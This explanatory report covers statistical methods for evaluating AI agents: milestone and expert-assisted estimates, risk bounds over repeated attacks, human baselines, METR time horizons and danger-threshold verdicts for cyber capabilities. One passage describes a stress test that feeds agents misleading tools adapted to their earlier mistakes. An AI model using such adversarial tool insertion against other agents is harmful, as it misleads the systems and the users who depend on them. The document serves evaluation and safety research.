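On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unassisted runs at each of the four stages. The upper end of the Bayesian 97.5% interval for the probability of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Ten failures at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 31%.

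Part of this precision comes from the starting assumption. Before any runs, the average success rate is assumed to be 1/2 for each stage, so the estimate for the whole task is 1/16 with four stages and 1/1,024 with ten. Dividing the same task into more stages therefore lowers the starting estimate.

### Successes by other routes

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that the agents could often complete, so that they could compare its estimates with measured success rates. The tasks had between two and eight stages and involved short programs, spreadsheets and puzzles. The agents used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and also ran each stage 100 times. Each run of a later stage continued from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage.

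They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right result at every stage, in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table gives all results as percentages, including those for expert best-of-N, Phuong and colleagues' second method.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Expert best-of-N |
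|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a script twice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debug a program | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Run a marathoner to the Moon | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
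| Fibonacci numbers | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Volume of freon | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

The milestone method worked well under strict grading, where the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, it fell outside for seven. That count is uncertain because each measured rate comes from 100 runs and has a standard error of up to 5 points, and two of the seven missed the interval by less than 2 points. But the milestone estimate was below the outcome-graded rate on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 points, compared with 2 points under strict grading.

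The gap comes from runs that reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate result as expected. Sometimes the agent found another route, as when it did a calculation in marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour the researchers expected. An agent can also skip a stage, guess its result, or do the work without reporting it. The tasks were deliberately sequential, which favours the milestone method. Real work allows more freedom. For example, a programmer repairing a large codebase can often fix its faults in any order.

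Only one of the ten tasks, the script, was hard enough to resemble those for which evaluators need the method. The milestone estimate for it was 0.1%, but the agent succeeded in three of 100 runs. The experiment is good evidence that the method misses alternative routes, but it provides little evidence of how large the error is on tasks where success is rare. The error could be larger on such tasks, because an unforeseen shortcut may be the only practical way for a weak agent to succeed.

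In the network example, suppose the agent also succeeds in 1% of runs by finding a copy of the file in an unprotected backup. Its true success rate is about 1.3%, but the milestone estimate is still 0.3%, and the upper end of its 95% interval is near 0.5%. With 240 complete runs, the evaluator would expect to see about three successes, and the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points, smaller than the milestone method's bias of 1 point. For a decision about safety, the estimate from complete runs is better, even though it is noisier, because the milestone estimate would make the evaluator confident that the danger was lower than it is.

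Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting other methods for rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. This method uses intermediate scores only to choose which partial runs to copy, so a run that succeeds by a route the scores don't cover still counts as a success.

### Scoring an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for tasks on which even the separate stages defeat the agent. An expert helps the agent to finish, and the amount of help becomes an estimate of how likely the agent was to succeed alone. The procedure is:

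1. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions.
2. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model.
3. The expert reads down the list and chooses the first action that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.
4. Choosing the action in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third.
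5. At the end, the evaluator adds up the bits and estimates the agent's chance of success as 2 to the power of minus the total.

This is the same as multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps. If the expert chooses the first, first, third and second actions in a run of four steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288.

The method resembles importance sampling, with the expert's choices as the proposal distribution. But each action's weight depends only on its position in the list, not on the ratio of the agent's probability of choosing it to the expert's, and is at most 1/2. An agent that needs no help in a 20-step run therefore gets an estimated success probability of about one in a million.

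The doubling task shows the flaw clearly. The agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on for eight stages. It succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%, or (1/2)⁸, which is the score the method gives for eight steps completed without any help.

Expert best-of-N estimates were below the outcome-graded success rate on all ten tasks. The highest estimate was 13.8%, on a task that the agent completed 76% of the time. Højmark and colleagues made three assisted runs per task, with 16 suggestions at each step, and excluded failed runs from the average. This exclusion could only raise the estimates, so it cannot explain why they were low.

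A conversion table cannot correct the score, because the same number of bits can correspond to very different success rates. Adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough trivial steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one. The weight can also be too high at a particular step. If only one of 16 suggestions would work and it happens to be the most probable, the formula gives 1/2, though the model might take such an action only about one time in 16.

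Alternatively, the expert can count how many suggestions at each step would make progress, and the evaluator can multiply these shares across steps. The same researchers tried this with ten suggestions per step. The estimate was within 10 percentage points of the strictly graded success rate on eight of the ten tasks. On the freon task, though, the estimate was 24%, while the agent met the strict standard in 58% of runs and got the final answer right in 91%. This method treats every suggestion that wouldn't make progress as a dead end, but an agent can often recover from an unhelpful step.

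Assisted runs can still help evaluators find tasks that an agent can nearly complete and the steps that hold it back, even though the number of bits is a poor estimate of its success rate.

### How many attempts a record of failures covers

A bound on an agent's success rate in a single attempt is not enough to judge the risk when someone can run the agent hundreds of times. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate the risk over many attempts for an agent that has failed every test at every stage. The risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The agent has to start again at stage 1 if a failed attack triggers an alarm and locks the attacker out, but it keeps its progress if, for example, a stolen password still works afterwards.

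Let an attempt be one try at one stage, let p be the success rate at each of k stages, and let B be the number of attempts. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is approximately

B × pᵏ if every failure resets progress, and

(B × p)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied the exact versions of these formulas to the "Implement paper" record, with ten failures at each of four stages. They asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The main steps are:

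1. If p is the same at every stage, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so higher values of p are implausible.
2. At this value, the chance of passing four stages in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.
3. If failures reset progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a sequence can end at any of B − 3 attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
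4. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes will do. Their probability is 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in 11, so the limit is 10.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the limits of 169 and 10 hold even if the stages have different success rates. The first limit is slightly conservative because a new sequence of four can begin only after a failure. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit from 169 to 185.

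Whether failures reset an agent's progress matters more than the contrast between 169 and 10 suggests. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at every stage would have at most a 1% chance of finishing in 169 attempts if failures reset its progress, but a more than 99.9% chance if it kept its progress.

Additional tests also help much more in the first case. The next table gives the number of attempts covered at the same risk limit and confidence level, using the simpler formula for resets.

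| Failures at each of four stages | Attempts covered if failures reset progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests multiplies the first limit by 11 to 15 but does not quite double the second. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures reset progress and 16 million if they do not.

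Many real tasks lie between these extremes because progress becomes permanent at certain checkpoints. Suppose an attack has three stages that the agent must pass without failing, then a checkpoint, then one final stage that it can retry. An agent that reaches the final stage will almost certainly pass it if it has many attempts. The evaluator should then divide the tests equally among the first three stages and run few or none on the last.

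### Prepared states and the states agents reach

All these limits depend on the untested assumption that the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use is never higher than its chance when it starts from the evaluator's prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. The limits can also fail if the agent skips stages or finds another route, which many agents did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

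In the script task from those experiments, the estimate depended heavily on the prepared state. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, all with poor solutions. The estimated success rate for the task was 0.1% when the second stage continued from these solutions and 4.3% when it continued from a human-written one. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%.

Stages can also share a cause of success. Suppose a model recognises the target software in one attack out of 20. When it does, it passes both stages of a two-stage task, and otherwise it passes neither. Tests from fresh prepared states would give a success rate of 5% at each stage, and multiplying these would give an estimate of 0.25% for the whole task. The true rate is 5%, because a model that passes the first stage always passes the second.

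An evaluator could detect this by starting the second stage from the agent's own successful runs, with their conversation and notes intact. This requires the agent to have passed the first stage at least once, and evaluators often use prepared states because it never has.

The milestone method loses its advantage without an assumption about how the stages are related. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo on software built from several components. The result implies that, for a task that requires success at every stage, 40 failures spread over four stages are no more informative than 40 failures at the whole task. Those 40 failures support an upper bound of about 9% on the chance that a single complete attempt succeeds, whereas the milestone calculation gives 1 in 16,600. The assumption makes the bound about 1,500 times lower, and no number of failures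 from the same prepared states can confirm that assumption.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their reanalysis as a conditional calculation, not a finding about the Gemini models. Its most useful result for evaluators is that the difference between the two kinds of failure can change the number of safe attempts from 169 to 10. A report that gives only the number of failed runs at each stage leaves out which kind of failure occurred.

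### Complete attempts at Google DeepMind

It is unclear whether any developer still used either method in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a more direct approach to cybersecurity evaluation. Models made between 10 and 200 complete attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

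Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, two of them by unintended shortcuts. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved. The shortcuts showed up because the model made complete attempts. Multiplying success rates at predefined stages could have missed them.

A newer set of 13 challenges simulated entire attacks with several stages, such as finding a weakness, exploiting it, exploring the network and then exploiting a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. Ten failed attempts at a challenge are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 200 failed attempts are compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. If the true rate were 1%, which 200 failures would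 not rule out, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

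## When a claim to beat humans is warranted

A claim that an agent beats humans rests on a comparison of two uncertain scores. The agent's score varies with the tasks and with random variation between runs. The human score also depends on who takes the test and the conditions they work under. The same agent can do better than one group of people and worse than another on the same tasks, so "superhuman" means little without a specified comparison group.

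### Better than whom, and under what conditions

Evaluators choose very different people to represent human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing and interpreting experiments, the evaluators hired 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each researcher to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. An agent could well beat the first group but lose to the second. A sample of the whole population would set an even lower bar because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, it would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline.

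Evaluators also have to state whether the agent beats the average person or the best. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline. This baseline is stricter than an average, and it gets stricter as more people attempt the task. If each expert independently passes a task 60% of the time, the better of two attempts passes 84% of the time and the best of five 99%. An agent that scores 70% beats the average expert but not the better of two. The comparison is uneven if one side is scored on its best attempt and the other on its average.

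Whether a model beats people can depend on the testing conditions, even when the people and tasks stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Thirteen models beat people under the first condition and six under the second. In a further test with 33 people, offering the original two to five answer options instead of two lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.

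Pay, time and tools matter for the same reason. A volunteer with no reason to try hard is easy to beat, as is an expert without their usual software. A complete claim might read: "On repairs to unfamiliar Python projects, with a four-hour limit and internet access, this agent succeeds more often on average than engineers with five years' experience who earn a bonus for each success." This claim covers only tasks like those in the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that models with "superhuman" scores on question-answering leaderboards often fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input.

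### The test

Let D be the agent's average score minus the human average. The data support the claim if the lower end of the 95% interval for D is above a margin δ:

D − 1.96 × SE(D) > δ.

The margin δ is zero for the claim "better than humans". The evaluator chooses a larger margin for "clearly better", such as 5 points, before seeing the results.

The standard error has to include variation from tasks, agent runs and people. When m people each attempt the same n tasks as the agent,

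SE(D)² = [Var(s_A) + Var(x_H) − 2Cov(x_A, x_H)]/n + S²/m.

Var(s_A) is the variance of the agent's scores across tasks, including random variation between its runs. Var(x_H) is the variance of the human success rate across tasks, and the covariance measures how much the same tasks tend to be hard for both the agent and the people. S is the standard deviation of the people's overall scores. The last term shrinks only if more people take the test.

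Suppose an agent attempts 150 tasks once each and scores 70%. Ten experts attempt the same tasks and average 60%. The experts' overall scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, and their success rate per task has a standard deviation of 30 points. Across tasks, the agent's results and the experts' success rates have a correlation of 0.6. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the analysis, with all figures in points.

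| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Human score of 60% treated as exact | 3.7 | 2.7 to 17.3 |
| 1,500 human attempts treated as independent | 3.9 | 2.3 to 17.7 |
| Ten experts, unpaired | 5.7 | −1.1 to 21.1 |
| Forty experts, unpaired | 4.8 | 0.6 to 19.4 |
| Ten experts, paired by task | 4.6 | 1.0 to 19.0 |
| Forty experts, paired by task | 3.5 | 3.2 to 16.8 |

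The first two analyses appear to show that the agent is better, but they leave out the variation between experts. With that variation included, the interval contains zero, so the claim that the agent beats humans is not warranted. Either testing 40 experts with the same average and spread or pairing by task would make it warranted.

The paired result is fragile because, with only ten experts, the multiplier should be about 2.05 instead of 1.96, which lowers the lower end of the interval to 0.6. None of these analyses supports a claim that the agent is better by 5 points. Adding tasks would help only up to a point, because ten experts with this spread leave a standard error of more than 3 points however many tasks they attempt.

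If the claim concerns only these ten people, variation between experts doesn't add to its uncertainty, just as task variance doesn't for a claim about one fixed benchmark. For example, the poker program Libratus beat four professionals, which supports a claim of this kind about those four players.

Beating the average expert is also a modest achievement when experts' scores vary this much. If the scores are normally distributed, an agent at 70% outscores about four in five experts, but the best of ten experts typically scores about 77%.

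The formula assumes that everyone attempts every task, but in long tests each person usually attempts only a few. The evaluator can then get the interval by resampling people, tasks and runs with replacement.

### What benchmark reports say about people

Most reports on image benchmarks leave out the information this test needs. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only about a fifth gave both. Without the number of participants and the spread of their scores, nobody can calculate the last term of the standard error. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

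A published score can be hard to reproduce when these details are missing. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. People in the *HumanVQA* experiment reached only 60.6% on a sample of the V\* questions, even with unlimited viewing and two answer options. They could not enlarge the images, which may explain much of the difference. Kang and colleagues note that the original score was meant only to show that people could do the task. Using it as the threshold for superhuman performance is misleading.

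*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools.

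### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation organisation, measures agents by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

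The calculation has four steps:

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times. If no usable time exists, an expert estimates the length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each run passes or fails.
3. A computer fits a logistic curve to the results, P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
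4. To find the uncertainty, the computer draws task families, then tasks within them, then runs, all with replacement. It refits the curve each time and takes the middle 95% of the horizons.

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon, h, of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies a slope, β, of about 0.6. On this curve, the agent succeeds at 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Because the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the estimated horizon. If the true success rate at 12 hours were 55% instead of 50%, with the same slope, the 50% horizon would be about 17 hours.

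The people in METR's tests are mostly professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they were paid extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. Someone already familiar with it would finish faster, so the task would count as shorter and the agent's horizon would be lower.

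A 12-hour horizon is not evidence that an agent beats these professionals. The human times come only from successful attempts, so the curve contains no human success rate to compare with the agent's 50%. To claim that the agent is better, an evaluator would have to compare how often the agent and the professionals succeed under the same limits.

### How precise the horizons are

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end comes from extending the curve beyond the data, since no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few long tasks and the times humans need for them are often guesses.

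METR tried to fix this in January 2026 with version 1.1 of the suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lack a valid human time.

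METR corrected an error in the fitting method on 3 March 2026. A penalty on β², which discourages extreme slopes, had made every curve too shallow. For strong models, whose horizons lie near the end of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were overestimated. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

That error was small next to the other uncertainties. Alexander Barry of METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by as much as 35%. In one experiment, Barry changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved Claude Opus 4.6's record, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and lengthened the horizon.

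A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. When Barry excluded the tasks METR had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

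METR's intervals include variation from tasks and runs, but not error in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

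How much human variation affects time horizons depends on whether the errors cancel out across tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in each human time and found that the intervals widened by only 14%, because independent errors in hundreds of tasks largely average out. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than the people they represent, by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that tasks take longer raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

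Thomas Kwa of METR writes that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. Kwa also acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. METR averages completion times using the geometric mean. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Using ordinary averages would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

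### Comparisons and trends

Kwa replies to criticism of the wide intervals that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This is the advantage of a paired design. Kwa concedes that it has limits here, and advises readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Excluding the public tasks usually changed other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, so the 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6 would not have cancelled out in a comparison with them.

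The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by 10% or more. An error that scales every task's human time by the same factor also scales every horizon equally, so the growth rate stays the same. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

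The choice of tasks affects the trend more. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, version 1.1. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the new suite, while that of one early GPT-4 model fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Equal growth in the horizon also need not mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models, letting difficulty rise with human time along a curve of any shape. For AI models, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted success on unseen task families better than METR's did.

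Other critics argue that the horizons are a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons predicted from benchmarks with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The predictions are extrapolations from a general index of AI capabilities, not METR measurements of those models, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But a large gap is consistent with METR's finding that horizons vary widely by type of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

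### What METR can still measure

By February 2026 even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could still show that such a model was well ahead of older ones, but not by how much.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to its full title, these abilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new suite as having much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially,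 but the models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI reached a similar result with tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capability index, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A claim that a model beats humans at programming therefore doesn't extend to the rest of a researcher's job.

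The current method also can't measure high reliability. Many jobs are worth handing to an agent only if it almost never fails, but Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The share of tasks with faulty scoring would have to be below 1%, or even a perfect agent would appear to fail too often.

### When one success is enough

Some achievements can be established without a statistical sample. If an agent writes a proof that solves a problem mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, then the theorem is proved and a confidence interval would add nothing. People still have to confirm once that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The proof also shows that the agent, with whatever help it had, did something no person had done before.

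A count of valid proofs does not show how often the agent succeeds. Twenty proofs from 25 attempted problems give a success rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of 59 to 93%. Twenty proofs from 2,500 problems give 0.8%, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.2%. The proofs are equally valid in both cases, but we need the number of attempts to estimate the agent's chance of solving the next problem.

An evaluator also cannot fairly compare success rates on open problems, because people have by definition solved none of them. To show that an agent is better at mathematics than a particular group of mathematicians, the evaluator would need problems that are new to both sides, the same time limit, and enough problems and people to pass the test above.

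## When a claim about a danger threshold is warranted

A claim about a danger threshold compares an uncertain score with a fixed number, such as a 50% success rate on a set of cyberattack tasks. Unlike a human baseline, the threshold adds no sampling error, but dangerous-capability evaluations often have few tasks and runs, and a wrong conclusion can do more harm.

### Three verdicts

Let τ be the threshold, and let L and U be one-sided 95% bounds on the agent's success rate. The true rate is below L in at most 5% of evaluations and above U in at most 5%. An evaluator can then reach one of three verdicts:

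- crossed, if L is above τ
- not crossed, if U is below τ
- unresolved, if τ lies between L and U.

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks and the threshold is 50%. The standard error is 6.9 points, and each bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the score, so L is 49% and U is 71%. The result is unresolved even though the score is 10 points above the threshold. If two thirds of the variance comes from random variation between runs of the same task, as in Miller's example, running each task four times halves the variance. If the average stays at 60%, L rises to 52% and the verdict becomes "crossed".

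A report that an agent "did not score significantly above the threshold" rules out only the first verdict. In the one-run example that statement is true, yet the agent's real success rate could be 71%. Small tests often fail to detect that an agent is above the threshold. With ten tasks, an agent has to solve nine to score significantly above 50%, so an agent with a true rate of 70% would fall short 85% of the time. To show safety, evaluators have to report U. Kaplan does the equivalent for changes in a model's behaviour. When a test detects no change, the result includes a bound on how large an undetected change could be.

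The burden of proof determines what happens after an unresolved result. If the developer must show that a model is below the threshold, U must fall below it, and an unresolved result leads to more safeguards. If a regulator must show that the model is above the threshold, L must exceed it, and an unresolved result leaves the model unrestricted. The burden of proof also affects how much testing takes place, because a developer with a safe model gains from a larger evaluation under the first rule, while any developer gains from a small one under the second.

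OpenAI gave a verdict of the third kind before it released GPT-6 Astra. It wrote that preliminary test results were too strong to rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how often the model must succeed. If "can" means "at least once", one genuine success is enough to show that a model has reached the level, but repeated failures can't prove that it hasn't.

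### Error rates from costs

The 5% error rate is a convention. An evaluator can instead derive one from the cost of a missed crossing, C_M, and the cost of a false alarm, C_F. If π is the probability that the agent is above the threshold, given the evidence, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

π × C_M > (1 − π) × C_F, or π > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If missing a crossing of the danger threshold is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should add safeguards whenever π, the probability that the agent's true success rate exceeds the threshold, is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an agent solves 20 of 50 tasks. If every success rate was considered equally likely before the test, π is 8%, so the evaluator should add safeguards even though the score is 10 percentage points below the threshold.

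A stricter standard for clearing an agent also fails more harmless agents. If the danger threshold is a 50% success rate, an evaluator who uses 50 tasks and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent can clear an agent that solves at most 18. An agent with a true success rate of 30% passes 86% of the time, but one with a true rate of 40% passes only 34% of the time. At a 1% error rate, the limit falls to 16 tasks, and the 30% agent passes 68% of the time. Using more tasks can reduce both the chance of clearing a dangerous agent and the chance of failing a harmless one. To give the 40% agent an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about 150 tasks.

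There is no agreement on how bad it is for an evaluation to miss that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that setting a limit requires weighing harm against benefit, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make these choices. A developer that sets its own error rates bears the losses from every false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed crossing.

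### Bounds for a handful of runs

The normal approximation is unreliable in small samples. After ten successes in ten runs, it gives a standard error of zero and a lower bound of 100%. Exact bounds, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, use the binomial distribution directly. The upper bound, U, is the exact bound already used for agents that mostly fail. The lower bound, L, is the success rate at which there is a 5% chance of at least the observed number of successes.

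| Result | Normal approximation, L and U | Exact, L and U |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 6% and 54% | 9% and 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 35% and 85% | 30% and 85% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% and 100% | 74% and 100% |
| 30 of 50 | 49% and 71% | 47% and 72% |

The first two rows are real results. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported on Claude Mythos Preview's performance in a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, succeeded six times in ten. The doubling is weak evidence of progress, because Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets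 of counts, gives a p-value of 0.37. Either result establishes that the model can complete the attack.

Exact bounds still require independent results. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) handled this well in a test of whether agents choose suitable software tools when others have added misleading ones. Each trial had ten rounds, and an agent's choice in one round affected the tools it was offered in the next, so the paper counted a whole trial as one result, a success only if the agent chose well in every round. After 1,000 trials with the most damaging kinds of misleading tool, the upper bound on the success rate was about 20%.

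That bound applies to the tools in the test, which the procedure adapted to each agent's earlier mistakes. Yeon and colleagues expect that without this adaptation, the result would be close to the agents' ordinary accuracy. The bound is therefore evidence that the agents are vulnerable to tools adapted in this way, but a poor estimate of how often they choose badly in everyday use.

### Borrowing strength from related tasks

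An evaluator may have ten tasks in each of several families, such as password theft, network exploration and exploit writing. Ten tasks say little about any one family, while a single average hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each family's score towards the overall average, and moves it further when the family has less data:

estimate = w × (family score) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = T²/(T² + s²).

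Here s is the standard error of the family's score, and T is the standard deviation of true success rates across families. Suppose the overall average is 60%, T is 10 points, and one family scores 90% on ten tasks. Then s is about 15 points, w is 0.29, and the estimate for that family is 69%. If the overall average and T are known, the standard error of this estimate is 8 points instead of 15.

AISI's *HiBayES* describes a software package that does this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the averages, the spread and each family's rate together. AISI built it because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, which keeps samples small. When AISI applied the package to GAIA, language models tended to solve a given task either every time or never. A statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted these results better than one that treated all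 runs at a given difficulty alike. In a comparison of two language models, the package gave differences similar to those from conventional t-tests, so its main benefit is in estimating results for small groups and representing the uncertainty in those estimates accurately.

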